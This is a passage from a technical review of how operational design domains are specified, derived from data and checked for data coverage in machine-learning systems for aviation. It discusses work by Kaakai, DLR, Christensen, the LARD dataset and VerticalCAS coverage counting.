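The categories become useful when Kaakai and colleagues combine them with what they call kinds of data. Each kind is defined by whether the developers used the data during learning, and whether the data lie in the model's domain, only in the constituent's domain, or in neither. Each combination of category and kind has a cell in a large table, where engineers list the possible effects of such data, the resulting requirements, architectural changes that would limit the harm, and learning assurance tasks. Kaakai and colleagues present the published entries as examples and do not claim that they are complete.

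| Data met in service | Effect or requirement | Architectural mitigation | Learning-assurance task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal and unseen, in the model's domain | Weak performance in some regions | Monitor for drift; switch to another function in weak regions | |
| Edge or feasible corner case, used in learning | Degraded or wrong response | Monitor extreme values; protect the envelope | Augment the data |
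| Nominal for the constituent, outside the model's domain | The model must not receive it, but the constituent must process it | Filter the input; switch to another function | |
| Outlier for the model | The model must not receive it | Filter the input; flag faulty inputs | Analyse outliers in case the domain should change |
| Inlier, unseen | Wrong response | Cross-check against a dissimilar input | |
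| Novelty, unseen | Wrong response | Monitor, mask or replace outputs | Identify the domain's parameters |

A departure at Mach 0.2 from an airfield 1,000 feet below sea level is nominal for the constituent but outside the model's domain, so the third row applies. The constituent must accept this take-off without passing its inputs to the model. Its pre-processing therefore has to recognise the altitude, and the system needs some other way to produce an answer, perhaps a conventional table of settings. The shortage of training data has created a requirement for a second function built without machine learning. An engineer who specified only one domain for the whole constituent could easily miss this requirement, and the model would then extrapolate below sea level without anyone having decided that it should.

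The cargo aircraft at Mach 0.45 is also outside the constituent's domain, so the surrounding subsystem has to detect this case and route it elsewhere. The developers should then examine such outliers found in service and decide whether to extend both domains, which would mean collecting data on faster take-offs and retraining the constituent.

One entry in the table requires developers to keep novelty data out of the training set. This requirement is hard to apply because developers can recognise such data only after they have identified the missing parameter. Until then, nobody can check whether a training set meets it.

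### Can a monitor catch novelty data?

Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring during operation may not detect novelty data at all. They argue that if some feature made these data detectable, the engineers would already have included it among the domain's parameters, and the data would no longer count as novelty. They therefore see a rigorous search for parameters during development as the main defence.

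In one example, the take-off domain has only two parameters, altitude and Mach number, and the developers have tacitly assumed that every take-off happens at the same air temperature as in their data. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given speed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. The model receives Mach 0.225 for a speed that would have been Mach 0.3 in the developers' data. Mach 0.225 is an ordinary value at 14,000 feet, and the model gives the output that suits that value, which is wrong for the actual conditions.

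The numbers in this example exaggerate the effect. The speed of sound grows with the square root of absolute temperature $T$, so at a constant speed

$$\frac{M_{\text{warm}}}{M_{\text{cool}}} = \sqrt{\frac{T_{\text{cool}}}{T_{\text{warm}}}}.$$

The standard temperature at 14,000 feet is about 260 kelvin, or −13 °C. For Mach 0.3 to fall to 0.225 at the same true airspeed, the air would have to be at about 190 °C. Air 30 °C warmer than standard, which is more plausible, would lower the Mach number only to about 0.284. Warm air can also reduce an engine's thrust, which can't be inferred from altitude and Mach number alone.

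The claim that a detectable feature would already be a parameter is too strong as a general argument, because it assumes that engineers list everything they can measure. In the example, nobody listed outside air temperature, even though airliners carry thermometers that measure it. The argument does hold for a monitor that checks only the listed parameters, because novelty data satisfy all of those by definition.

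Other monitors receive more information. An out-of-distribution check might flag the smeared lens from the previous section, even if the ODD has no parameter for dirt, because the smear affects the image. (Later sections cover how such checks work and how often they fail.) The take-off model receives only two numbers, and on the hot day both are the same as on some ordinary day, so any monitor that uses only those two numbers must give the same result on both days.

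Kaakai and colleagues allow an exception when the model's response breaks a range limit, because the system can then mask or replace the response. But this exception doesn't cover their own temperature example. If the model receives the same two numbers as on an ordinary day, it gives the same response, so a fixed limit that accepts the response on an ordinary day will accept it in this case too. To catch the error, the system needs information that the model lacks. It could compare the aircraft's actual acceleration with the expected acceleration. For the runway detector, it could compare the reported runway position with a surveyed position in a database. A disagreement of 300 metres would reveal a fault even if nobody had anticipated its cause.

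So traces in the input or independent checks on the output can reveal only some novelty data. The developers cannot know in advance how many of the unknown cases are detectable. This is a good reason to accept the emphasis on finding parameters, even without accepting the argument for it.

When a range is too narrow, as with the cargo aircraft, developers soon learn of the mistake because aircraft exceed the range and the monitor raises alarms. The monitor raises no alarm about a missing parameter, such as temperature on the hot day, so a year without alarms is weak evidence that the list of parameters is complete. According to Kaakai and colleagues, developers discover such gaps through testing, validation of the domain, or analysis of data from service, and then add a parameter or change a range. Once they have added temperature, they can either exclude hot days or collect data on them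 and include them in the domain. EASA allows the second option, provided that the developers analyse the data first and follow a policy for upgrading the ODD.

### The DLR table

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner, Christensen and colleagues at DLR, proposes a plain table as the format for the finished document, adapted from an ISO standard for road vehicles. The method began in Werner's master's thesis, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), which two co-authors of the later paper supervised.

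Each row of the table lists one attribute, its value and unit, and a qualifier that marks it as included in or excluded from the domain. The rows are grouped into scenery (whatever stays in place), environment (mainly weather and communications) and dynamic elements (the aircraft itself and others that move). The constituent's table has an extra group for operating parameters that other components introduce. It also has two extra columns for the attribute's distribution and the sensor or other source that supplies the attribute.

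The developers initialise the table from the concept of operations and the OD, refine it with standards, sensor specifications, existing data sets and expert advice, and then have independent experts verify and validate it. During refinement, they also project the system's attributes into the form in which the constituent receives them.

The DLR team tested the method on PYCASX, a research program in Python that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. Established systems of this kind look up their advice in tables that take up a lot of memory, and PYCASX uses neural networks to compress them. One constituent advises pilots to climb or descend, and another advises them to turn. These are some of the 16 rows for the climb-or-descend constituent.

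| Group | Attribute | Value | Distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Flight rules | Instrument or visual | | |
| Dynamic elements | Vertical speed of the other aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | | Radio broadcast |
| Dynamic elements | Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −10,000 to 10,000 ft | | |
| Dynamic elements | Time until the aircraft are too close | 0 to 60 s | | |
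| Dynamic elements | Pilot's reaction time | 0 s | Constant | |
| Operating parameters | GPS inaccuracy | None | Constant | GPS |

Relative altitude is an example of projection. The system's OD gives each aircraft's altitude as 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the constituent needs only the difference between the two altitudes, so its table omits absolute altitude. The 10,000-foot limit on relative altitude follows from the other rows. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet a minute and the other descends at the same rate, they can close a gap of 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds allowed. An assessor can trace this limit back to numbers in the OD, as DA-03 requires.

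Werner and colleagues judge that they fully met 8 of the 11 requirements they drew from five of EASA's objectives, and partly met the other three. They compare their result with the six numerical ranges that make up another research consortium's ODD for a similar system. The DLR table for turning advice includes those six ranges and adds attributes such as how fast the aircraft can turn, which affects what advice is best. It also restricts the other aircraft to aeroplanes, whereas the six ranges alone would allow helicopters in the data.

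The method therefore adds a format, an order of work and a record of where each value comes from to EASA's objectives. It also adds a rule that attributes missing from the table are assumed to have no effect on the system, an assumption the developers must validate. Under this rule, leaving out air temperature in the take-off example would be a false claim that temperature has no effect, rather than just a gap in the specification. But the rule does not help anyone think of temperature, because there is no limit to the attributes a table leaves out.

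PYCASX was a fairly easy test because, like the altitude advisory from Collins, it works on numbers instead of images, and published standards already describe much of its environment. Some of the entries in its domain table are research conventions. The table sets the pilot's reaction time to exactly zero and assumes perfect GPS, so every real flight falls outside the domain. The team took the reaction time from previous research and justified the GPS assumption by the high accuracy of GPS. Both entries would need realistic ranges before anyone could base a safety case on the table.

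A more lasting limit, which Werner and colleagues acknowledge, is that the format cannot express a condition that involves time or several parameters at once. Each row gives a range, and the domain includes every combination of the included values. The table therefore could not exclude from the take-off envelope the impossible case of an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet. It also cannot state that a speed is acceptable under instrument rules but not under visual ones. EASA's definition of an ODD takes account of such dependencies, so an applicant would have to record them elsewhere. The team suggests moving to a formal modelling language, which would also let software check the specification for contradictions, though pilots and other non-specialists would find it harder to read.

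The distribution column is the biggest departure from a conventional list of conditions, but it is mostly empty. The team filled it in only for attributes with a single value, which they marked "constant". They say the other distributions depend on the collected data, so developers can add them only after collection. But they also describe the table as a blueprint for sampling those data, and it is hard to see how it can guide the sampling if it is completed afterwards. If developers copy the distributions from the data set, the data will match the specification whatever conditions the aircraft meets in service. A table completed with data from the clear airport A would show no discrepancy at the foggy airport B until somebody compared it with B's weather.

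Frequencies used to guide data collection have to come from outside the data set, for example from radar records of past encounters or weather statistics for the intended routes. The DLR team could not tell whether EASA would let an applicant derive an ODD from collected data, so it assumed that the ODD must come only from higher-level requirements. Christensen and colleagues, who include several members of the DLR team, start from the data instead.

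## Deriving the domain boundary from collected data

Engineers can also define a domain by recording a system in operation and drawing a boundary around the records. Christensen and colleagues propose doing this where no adequate written domain exists, as with some older systems, or where the parameters depend on one another through something complicated, such as the weather. Experts can often give a plausible range for each parameter but find it much harder to specify which combinations can occur. Recorded data already reflect those combinations.

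The boundary depends on the rule used to turn a finite set of data points into a region, and the simplest rules produce regions that are too large.

### Boxes and convex hulls

A box runs from the lowest to the highest value of each parameter and includes every combination in between. For the take-off envelope in the previous section, a box would include the aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) report in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* that most earlier work on optimising industrial processes with learned models used boxes, although plant data usually do not fill one.

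A polytope is a region with flat faces, such as the pentagon that Kaakai and colleagues drew to exclude that point. An engineer can choose the faces by hand or compute the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the data. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A hull contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it cannot have a hole. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of points on a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle.

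The recorded positions of other aircraft relative to one's own would form a similar ring, because pilots keep their distance. The convex hull of those positions would include zero separation, which is a collision, even if no recorded aircraft came within a mile. A convex hull also fills gaps between separate clusters. Several polytopes together can follow such shapes, but Schweidtmann and colleagues consider the available algorithm impractical when there are many points or dimensions.

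### One-class support vector machines and density level sets

A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary from examples that all belong to the domain. It gives each point $x$ the score

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x_i, x) - \rho, \qquad K(x_i, x) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x_i - x\rVert^2),$$

and the point is inside if the score is at least zero. The kernel $K$ measures similarity to a training point $x_i$, and falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. Training sets the weights $a_i$ and the offset $\rho$. Only points on or beyond the boundary keep a positive weight, and a setting called $\nu$ caps the share of training points that may fall outside. The region can have holes and separate pieces, but its shape depends heavily on $\gamma$, which Schweidtmann and colleagues say is difficult to choose automatically. A large $\gamma$ makes the boundary cling to single points. (They describe the effect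 the other way round, which does not fit the formula they print.)

The other common approach estimates the probability density $f$ of the data and keeps the level set $\{x : \hat f(x) \ge t\}$, the region where the estimated density is at least $t$. *Kernel Estimation of Density Level Sets* notes that this method makes no assumption about the region's shape. Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, proved how fast such estimates converge, assuming that the density is smooth where its value is near $t$ and that it does not stay close to $t$ over too large an area.

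If $t$ is chosen so that the level set holds 99% of the probability, the set is, under mild conditions, the smallest region that does so. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) calls this a minimum volume set. Because it is made up of the most common conditions, it can exclude rare ones that the component must handle. At airport A from the first section, fog affects 1% of approaches, so the set could leave out fog altogether, even though the runway detector has to work in it.

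### How the kernel-based ODD works

Christensen and colleagues developed a kernel method specifically for ODDs, with an open-source tool called autoSAFE. They first divide the records into inside points, which belong to the domain, and outside points, which do not. They set some of the inside records aside, merge repeated records of the same condition among the rest, and use the remaining points as anchors. Each anchor $x_i$ has a local affinity, which is 1 at the anchor and falls with distance. With one parameter, it is

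$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

The global affinity combines all $N$ anchors:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

A point therefore has a high affinity if it is close to one anchor or moderately close to several.

The width $\sigma_i$ depends on the distance $d_i$ from the anchor to its nearest neighbour. Apart from a tiny lower limit, the default rule for one parameter is $\sigma_i^2 = \tilde d^{\,2} \ln N \, e^{-d_i/\tilde d}$, where $\tilde d$ is the median of these distances. An isolated anchor gets a narrow kernel, because a single record is weak evidence about conditions around it.

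Suppose the runway detector has only three anchors, at visibilities of 800, 900 and 1,200 metres. Their nearest-neighbour distances are 100, 100 and 300 metres, so the median is 100. The rule gives the first two anchors a width of about 64 metres and the third a width of about 23. At 950 metres, the global affinity is

$$\alpha(950) = 1 - (1-0.062)(1-0.734)(1-0.000) \approx 0.75.$$

| Visibility | Affinity to 800 m | Affinity to 900 m | Affinity to 1,200 m | Global affinity |
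|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 m | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.000 | 0.93 |
| 950 m | 0.062 | 0.734 | 0.000 | 0.75 |
| 1,150 m | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.10 |

The points at 950 and 1,150 metres are each 50 metres from their nearest anchor, but the point at 1,150 metres has a far lower affinity because its anchor is isolated.

Next, the procedure finds the outside point with the highest affinity, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats until every outside point's affinity is below a chosen limit. Christensen and colleagues prove that this always ends. If 950 metres were a known outside point and the limit were 0.1, the procedure would have to halve $\sigma^2$ for the 900-metre anchor four times. This would reduce the affinity at 950 metres to 0.07, but it would also reduce the affinity at 850 metres from 0.93 to 0.74.

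In the last step, the developer sets the threshold for membership using the inside records reserved at the start. The developer first chooses a false-exclusion budget, the share of valid conditions that the domain may wrongly reject. With 999 reserved records and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity among them. A future inside record then has at most a 1% probability of falling below the threshold. This holds if the record is exchangeable with the reserved ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source under the same conditions.

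The budget does not limit how many invalid conditions the domain accepts. It is also an average over operation, because the reserved records keep their original frequencies. These frequencies don't affect the kernels, but they do affect the threshold and so the final boundary. At airport A, the excluded 1% could again be mostly fog, since sparse foggy records tend to have low affinities.

### Results on artificial domains

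Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial domains with known boundaries. For each one, they drew 1,000 anchors and ranked 100,000 test points by affinity, then did the same with several established methods. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking. (Precision is the share of accepted points that are truly inside, and recall is the share of truly inside points that the method accepts.)

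| Method | Square cut by a line | Ring | Two discs | Curved band | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoSAFE | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

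The kernel method clearly outperforms the hull on the two discs and the curved band, but it does not rank first on any of the five domains. A simple score based on distance to the five nearest anchors came within 0.002 of it on every domain. Christensen and colleagues want a region that is the same whatever the order of the records and is consistent with known outside points. They do not claim better density estimation. An ordinary kernel density estimate also gives the same region in any order, so the treatment of outside points seems the more distinctive contribution.

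The false-exclusion budget worked as intended, with observed rates between 0.63% and 1.10% for a budget of 1%. The method was less accurate on slanted domains because its kernels stretch only along the parameter axes. With 1,000 anchors, the overlap with the true region (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.916 for a narrow band parallel to an axis and 0.744 for the most steeply slanted one. This is a weakness in a method meant to capture dependencies between parameters, though the overlap improves with more anchors.

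### The aviation test

The team then built domains for the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 and 385,925 anchors respectively. It compared each with a known domain from earlier research, using a million test points. Precision stayed above 0.99 at every threshold. With a false-exclusion budget of 10%, the thresholds were 0.992 for the vertical system and 0.986 for the horizontal one, so a point with an affinity of 0.95 would fall outside either domain. Recall at those thresholds was 0.592 and 0.461, because the recorded states don't cover large parts of the known domains.

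The high precision is weak evidence for the kernel method because both known domains are boxes. A box is convex, so a convex hull of points inside it can never extend beyond it and would have had perfect precision on this test. The test therefore cannot show whether the kernel method handles holes better than a convex hull does. In the vertical data, the other aircraft never climbs or descends, though Christensen and colleagues call this a real-world use case.

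In a more informative experiment, they removed all the vertical system's states with at most 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds until closest approach. They checked how often each method wrongly accepted held-out points from the removed region. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them and the kernel method 4.2%. When they supplied states from the region as known outside points, the kernel method's rate fell to 0.55%. In one run with 62,192 outside points, the procedure took 4,389 steps and narrowed 235 of the 20,000 kernels.

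### What the convergence proof assumes

Christensen and colleagues also prove that their region approaches the true one as the number of anchors grows, in the sense that the volume of the points that belong to only one of the two regions goes to zero. The proof covers any fixed threshold but not the shrinking around outside points. The kernels have to narrow as anchors accumulate, because otherwise their overlapping edges push the boundary outwards.

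The proof assumes that the true region is bounded and has a reasonably regular boundary, and that the anchors are independent and uniformly distributed over the whole region. Anchors taken from flight records are neither independent nor uniformly distributed, because successive records from one flight are strongly related and aircraft spend most of their time in a few common states. Merging repeated records makes the anchors somewhat more even, but it cannot add conditions that nobody recorded. For example, if no flight in the data landed at dusk, adding more flights on the same schedule would not extend the domain to dusk landings.

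### Is the method circular?

If a developer derives the domain from the collected data, the data will be complete for that domain almost by definition, just as frequencies copied from the data into the DLR table would always match the data. A developer with no foggy images, for example, would get a domain without fog, and checking the data against that domain would reveal nothing missing.

The derived domain can also include unsafe conditions and leave out conditions that matter for safety. If crews often fly unstable approaches, the domain includes them because they are in the records. Near-collisions are so rare that a domain drawn from ordinary flights would probably leave them out. Leaving them out describes the data accurately, but a collision-avoidance system is built to work in those encounters.

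Christensen and colleagues concede most of this. They acknowledge that the derived domain reflects where operational data are dense, not which conditions are safe, and that safety within it must be shown separately. They have not tested how the method performs when operation differs from the recorded data or when records are mislabelled. They offer the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case, to support expert specification rather than replace it. They also accept that, without independent information about what belongs in the domain, their method cannot confirm that the ODD and data sets are appropriate, which EASA's objective DM-08 requires the applicant to do.

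This is a good answer for a limited use of the method, but it means the domain is no longer derived from data alone. They also suggest that regions of low affinity can expose gaps in the data. But such a region is outside the derived domain, so it counts as a gap only if someone has another reason to think the system will operate there. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) describes a helpful distinction in the ISO standard on ODDs between the ODD and the "target operational domain", the real conditions that a system may encounter, whether or not anyone has recorded them.

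A boundary derived from the records is therefore most useful when an engineer compares it with one drawn from expert knowledge and examines where the two differ. Take-offs by heavy cargo aircraft above Mach 0.4 would appear as records outside the experts' boundary. Large empty areas inside the experts' boundary would show where the experts included impossible combinations or the developers collected too little data.

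The model's performance can provide another independent check on the boundary. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024), by Schultz and colleagues, also measures how densely the training data surround a new point, then uses the model's errors on held-out data to choose the cutoff. Points in sparse areas generally had larger errors, and the domain ends where the model does worse than a naive one. A developer of the runway detector could similarly treat recorded approaches on which it failed as outside the domain. This would exclude some unsafe conditions in the records but reveal nothing about unrecorded ones. The developer would also need new data to estimate the failure rate, because excluding known failures makes the rate on the old data too low.

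### More dimensions, pixels and text

In the convergence proof, the typical distance between neighbouring anchors shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of anchors and $n$ is the number of parameters. Halving this distance takes $2^n$ times as many anchors, or 4 times as many with two parameters, 32 times with five and 128 times with seven.

The effect already appears in the five-dimensional test. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the kernel method wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside the domain, because many weak affinities added up to a high one. Setting the threshold from reserved records largely solved this. In tests on three domains, including the five-dimensional one, the method then excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points. Christensen and colleagues also found that narrower kernels helped in higher dimensions, but they leave a justified rule for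 choosing the width to future work.

Convex hulls have the opposite problem in many dimensions, where they exclude too much. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the existing data unless the amount of data grows exponentially with the dimension. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) finds that test images from a standard collection of small photographs lie outside the hull of the training images, though fairly close to it. A hull in pixel space would therefore reject ordinary images that a network can classify correctly.

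The number of pixels overstates the difficulty somewhat, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels would allow. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a density estimate that uses the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. This estimate correlates with model error in simulations of atoms.

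But fewer dimensions would not be enough, because the kernel method also needs distances between points to be meaningful. This is already a problem for the horizontal collision-avoidance system. It describes the other aircraft's relative heading as an angle from −180° to 180°, so the kernels treat 179° and −179° as 358° apart, although they differ by only 2°. The kernels also treat differences between the numerical codes for the system's previous advice as distances, so advice 0 counts as four times as far from advice 4 as from advice 1.

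Engineers can correct such problems for named parameters because they know what each number means. They can also trace each parameter to the operating conditions of the whole system, as EASA requires. A single pixel has no such meaning, and turning the camera slightly can change thousands of pixel values while the runway looks much the same. Text has no built-in coordinates, and sentences that share most of their words can be opposite instructions, such as "Land on runway 27" and "Do not land on runway 27".

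A neural network could convert images or text into vectors with more meaningful distances between them, but the boundary would then depend on what that network had learned. Christensen and colleagues exclude learned detectors from their comparison because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

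## Checking that the data cover the domain

A coverage check is informative only if the domain was defined from something other than the data. EASA asks for this check near the end of development, under objective DM-08. The applicant confirms that it identified the input space correctly, reassesses the ODD, and verifies that the test data cover all of it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".

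Under EASA's definition, a complete data set need only cover the ODD sufficiently, and the applicant specifies what is sufficient in its own data requirements. Even so, a data set of fixed size usually can't both cover every part of the ODD well and match how often each part occurs in operation.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose that fog affects 1% of approaches at airport A and that 2% take place at night, independently of fog. A developer can collect 10,000 test images for the runway detector and wants at least 100 for each combination of conditions.

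| Conditions | Share of approaches | Representative set | At least 100 of each | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 97.02% | 9,702 | 9,602 | 2,500 |
| Clear night | 1.98% | 198 | 198 | 2,500 |
| Foggy day | 0.98% | 98 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Foggy night | 0.02% | 2 | 100 | 2,500 |

The representative set has two images of foggy nights. Raising that to 100 gives foggy nights 50 times their real share. If the rarest combination has share $p$ and the developer wants $m$ images of it, a representative set needs about $m/p$ images, or 500,000 here.

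The detector fails on 1 foggy approach in 100, so the representative set, with its 100 foggy images, has a 37% chance of showing no failures in fog. The even split would reveal many such failures, but because half of its images are foggy, its raw error rate would be about 50 in 10,000, while the true rate at airport A is 2 in 10,000 (assuming that darkness makes no difference). The developer would wrongly conclude that the detector's error rate exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000.

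Weighting solves much of this problem. If the developer measures the error rate separately for each combination and weights it by that combination's real share at airport A, the evenly split images give the correct overall error rate for A on average. With airport B's shares, the same images do this for B. The developer can therefore collect images to cover every combination and restore the real proportions afterwards, provided that someone knows those proportions and that the images of each combination are typical of it. Weighting cannot make up for a combination that has no images.

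The same conflict affects training. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a two-year research project for EASA, calls the trade-off necessary because a model learns rare cases properly only if developers amplify them. The report also found that writers on data quality mostly use "completeness" to mean that no values are missing. A table with no blank fields is complete in that sense even if every row describes clear weather.

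### How EASA suggests testing each property

To check that a dataset is complete, EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes, with one dimension per operating parameter, and counting the data points in each box. The applicant decides how finely to divide each parameter.

Another suggestion is principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the two or three directions in which they vary most, so that a person can inspect them. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly and suggests thinning out clusters or adding examples to empty areas. These changes are sensible for completeness, but they make the data less representative if the clusters reflect common conditions. Some empty areas will also represent combinations that cannot occur.

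EASA mentions standard statistical tests for checking whether data are representative. A chi-square test compares the number of examples in each category with the expected number, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Both need a reference distribution, and EASA acknowledges that getting reliable information about distributions in the ODD is one of the main difficulties.

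Engineers often run such tests on one parameter at a time, which can miss gaps in how parameters combine. Suppose 20% of approaches at airport B are foggy and 20% are at night. A data set with 60% clear days, 20% foggy days and 20% clear nights matches both figures but has no foggy nights. The draft definition for ED-324 seems to allow such gaps, because it requires the data to cover each parameter's full range and match its specified distribution, with no mention of combinations.

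EASA says that tests of image data on parameters such as brightness may be too shallow, since nobody can list every background. It describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that takes a whole data set and returns the probability that it is in-distribution. The applicant checks that the function gives high values for data sets known to be in-distribution and low values for others. This needs no labels, but it needs out-of-distribution examples, and the quality of the check depends on how varied they are.

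### A runway data set built to a written domain

Engineers from Airbus, the French aerospace research centre ONERA and several other organisations have built LARD, an open data set for runway detection. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* describes how they fitted it to a domain. The data set is for the first stage of their three-stage landing system, a detector that draws a box around the runway. The second stage finds the runway's four corners within the box, and a conventional program then calculates the aircraft's position from the corners.

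The team began with a "generic landing approach cone", defined by three parameters for the aircraft's position and three for its attitude.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the ground to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

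The team then narrowed the domain to make the task manageable. The runway must have the standard stripes at its threshold and be fully visible, and the aircraft must be in the approach cone of only one runway. They also limited the domain to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which they used to render images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can simulate both, but the published checks apply only to clear daylight. Part of the domain therefore resulted from the limits of the available tool, and the team notes that such restrictions have to be reported back to the engineers responsible for the whole system.

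A user chooses a runway and how many images to produce. The software generates camera positions and angles within the cone, renders the views and calculates where the runway's corners fall in each image, so nobody has to label them by hand. With thousands of images per runway, many views are nearly the same and the model may memorise them, but a few dozen may not include the extremes of each parameter. The team also added real landing videos from YouTube, which do need manual labelling.

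To check completeness, the team plotted the aircraft positions in three dimensions and mapped the airports. The random positions in the training set span the whole cone, and the airports include varied runways and surroundings. But the position plot leaves out yaw, pitch and roll, so it can't show whether the data include, for example, a strong roll close to the ground. Dividing each of the six position and angle parameters into only ten intervals would produce a million combinations.

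Representativeness was checked by comparing histograms of the training and test images for the runway's position in the image, the shape and area of the box around it, and how much of the box it fills. The two sets were broadly similar. But the comparison assumes that the test set represents the domain, and most of the similarity could come from using the same generator for both. Real approaches cluster around a standard descent path, while the generated images use random positions throughout the cone, so the data are probably more complete than representative.

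The team reports several shortcomings. Few images have large boxes, which could bias learning for the last moments before landing. Real images are scarce, and their runways appear slightly towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpit. Some real images may have a hidden runway corner, which the domain excludes. The largest gap is that nobody has yet verified how well the synthetic images match what a camera would capture in operation, which the team leaves to future work. EASA would ideally like real-world test data, supplemented by synthetic data.

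### Counting combinations for VerticalCAS

Counting the combinations of parameter values that occur in the data is a much stricter check than plotting the data. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose such a count in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* and apply it to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend.

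Their method begins by grouping related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, where this does not hide differences that matter for safety. (VerticalCAS has only five parameters, so they skipped this step.) The engineers then look for dependencies between parameters. Some follow exactly from physics, while others are statistical and require estimates from data. The dependencies lead to constraints, which remove impossible or harmless combinations. Finally, the engineers divide each parameter into bins, with narrower bins where small differences affect safety more, and count

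$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{required combinations with at least one data point}}{\text{required combinations}}.$$

The data pass only if $r_{\text{cov}} = 1$. This is stricter than EASA's definition of completeness, which requires sufficient coverage, with the level specified in the data requirements.

| Parameter | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
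| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine values | 9 |

The first four parameters give 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 = 6,144,000 combinations, and including the previous advisory raises this to 55,296,000. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters from earlier work. Even if each row had fallen into a different combination, they would have covered less than 4% of the total.

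They therefore reduced the number of combinations to 192,000. They merged the nine previous advisories into one bin, arguing that the previous advisory keeps the advice consistent and does not describe the geometry of the encounter. They also used a single bin for the other aircraft's vertical rate, because that aircraft flies level in all their scenarios.

Two constraints then reduced the number by another 60.2%. One depends on how far an aircraft can climb or descend in the time left. A near mid-air collision here means a vertical separation of less than 100 feet, and the aircraft's own rate is at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With $\tau$ seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only from a relative altitude of up to

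$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau)\ \text{feet}.$$

This is 367 feet at 5 seconds, 633 feet at 10 seconds, and the full 1,500 feet at about 26 seconds. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as when one's own aircraft is below the other and descending.

| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five parameters | 55,296,000 |
| Previous advisories merged | 6,144,000 |
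| Other aircraft's vertical rate fixed | 192,000 |
| After both constraints | 76,416 |
| Covered by the data | 2,001 |

The constraints lowered coverage from 3.36% to 2.62% because they removed more than two thirds of the covered combinations. The volume of data was clearly misleading, since 1.97 million rows occupied only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues had not designed the original scenarios for coverage. The software also lists the 74,415 missing combinations, which engineers can convert back into altitudes, rates and times. They can then simulate those encounters and measure coverage again. One encounter passes through up to 60 time bins, so closing the gaps would take at least about 1,240 well-chosen encounters, which seems feasible in simulation.

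### Did the reduction remove anything important?

Stefani and colleagues describe the reduction as conservative and say it discards no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude limit, which assumes the fastest possible climb or descent, but doubtful for the rule about aircraft that are moving apart. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is descending gently, with another aircraft 300 feet above it and 30 seconds left. The rule removes this case as harmless. But VerticalCAS might wrongly advise the pilot to climb, and the altitude limit assumes that the aircraft could climb 1,600 feet in that time. The combination is therefore relevant to safety, because testing it could expose the bad advice.

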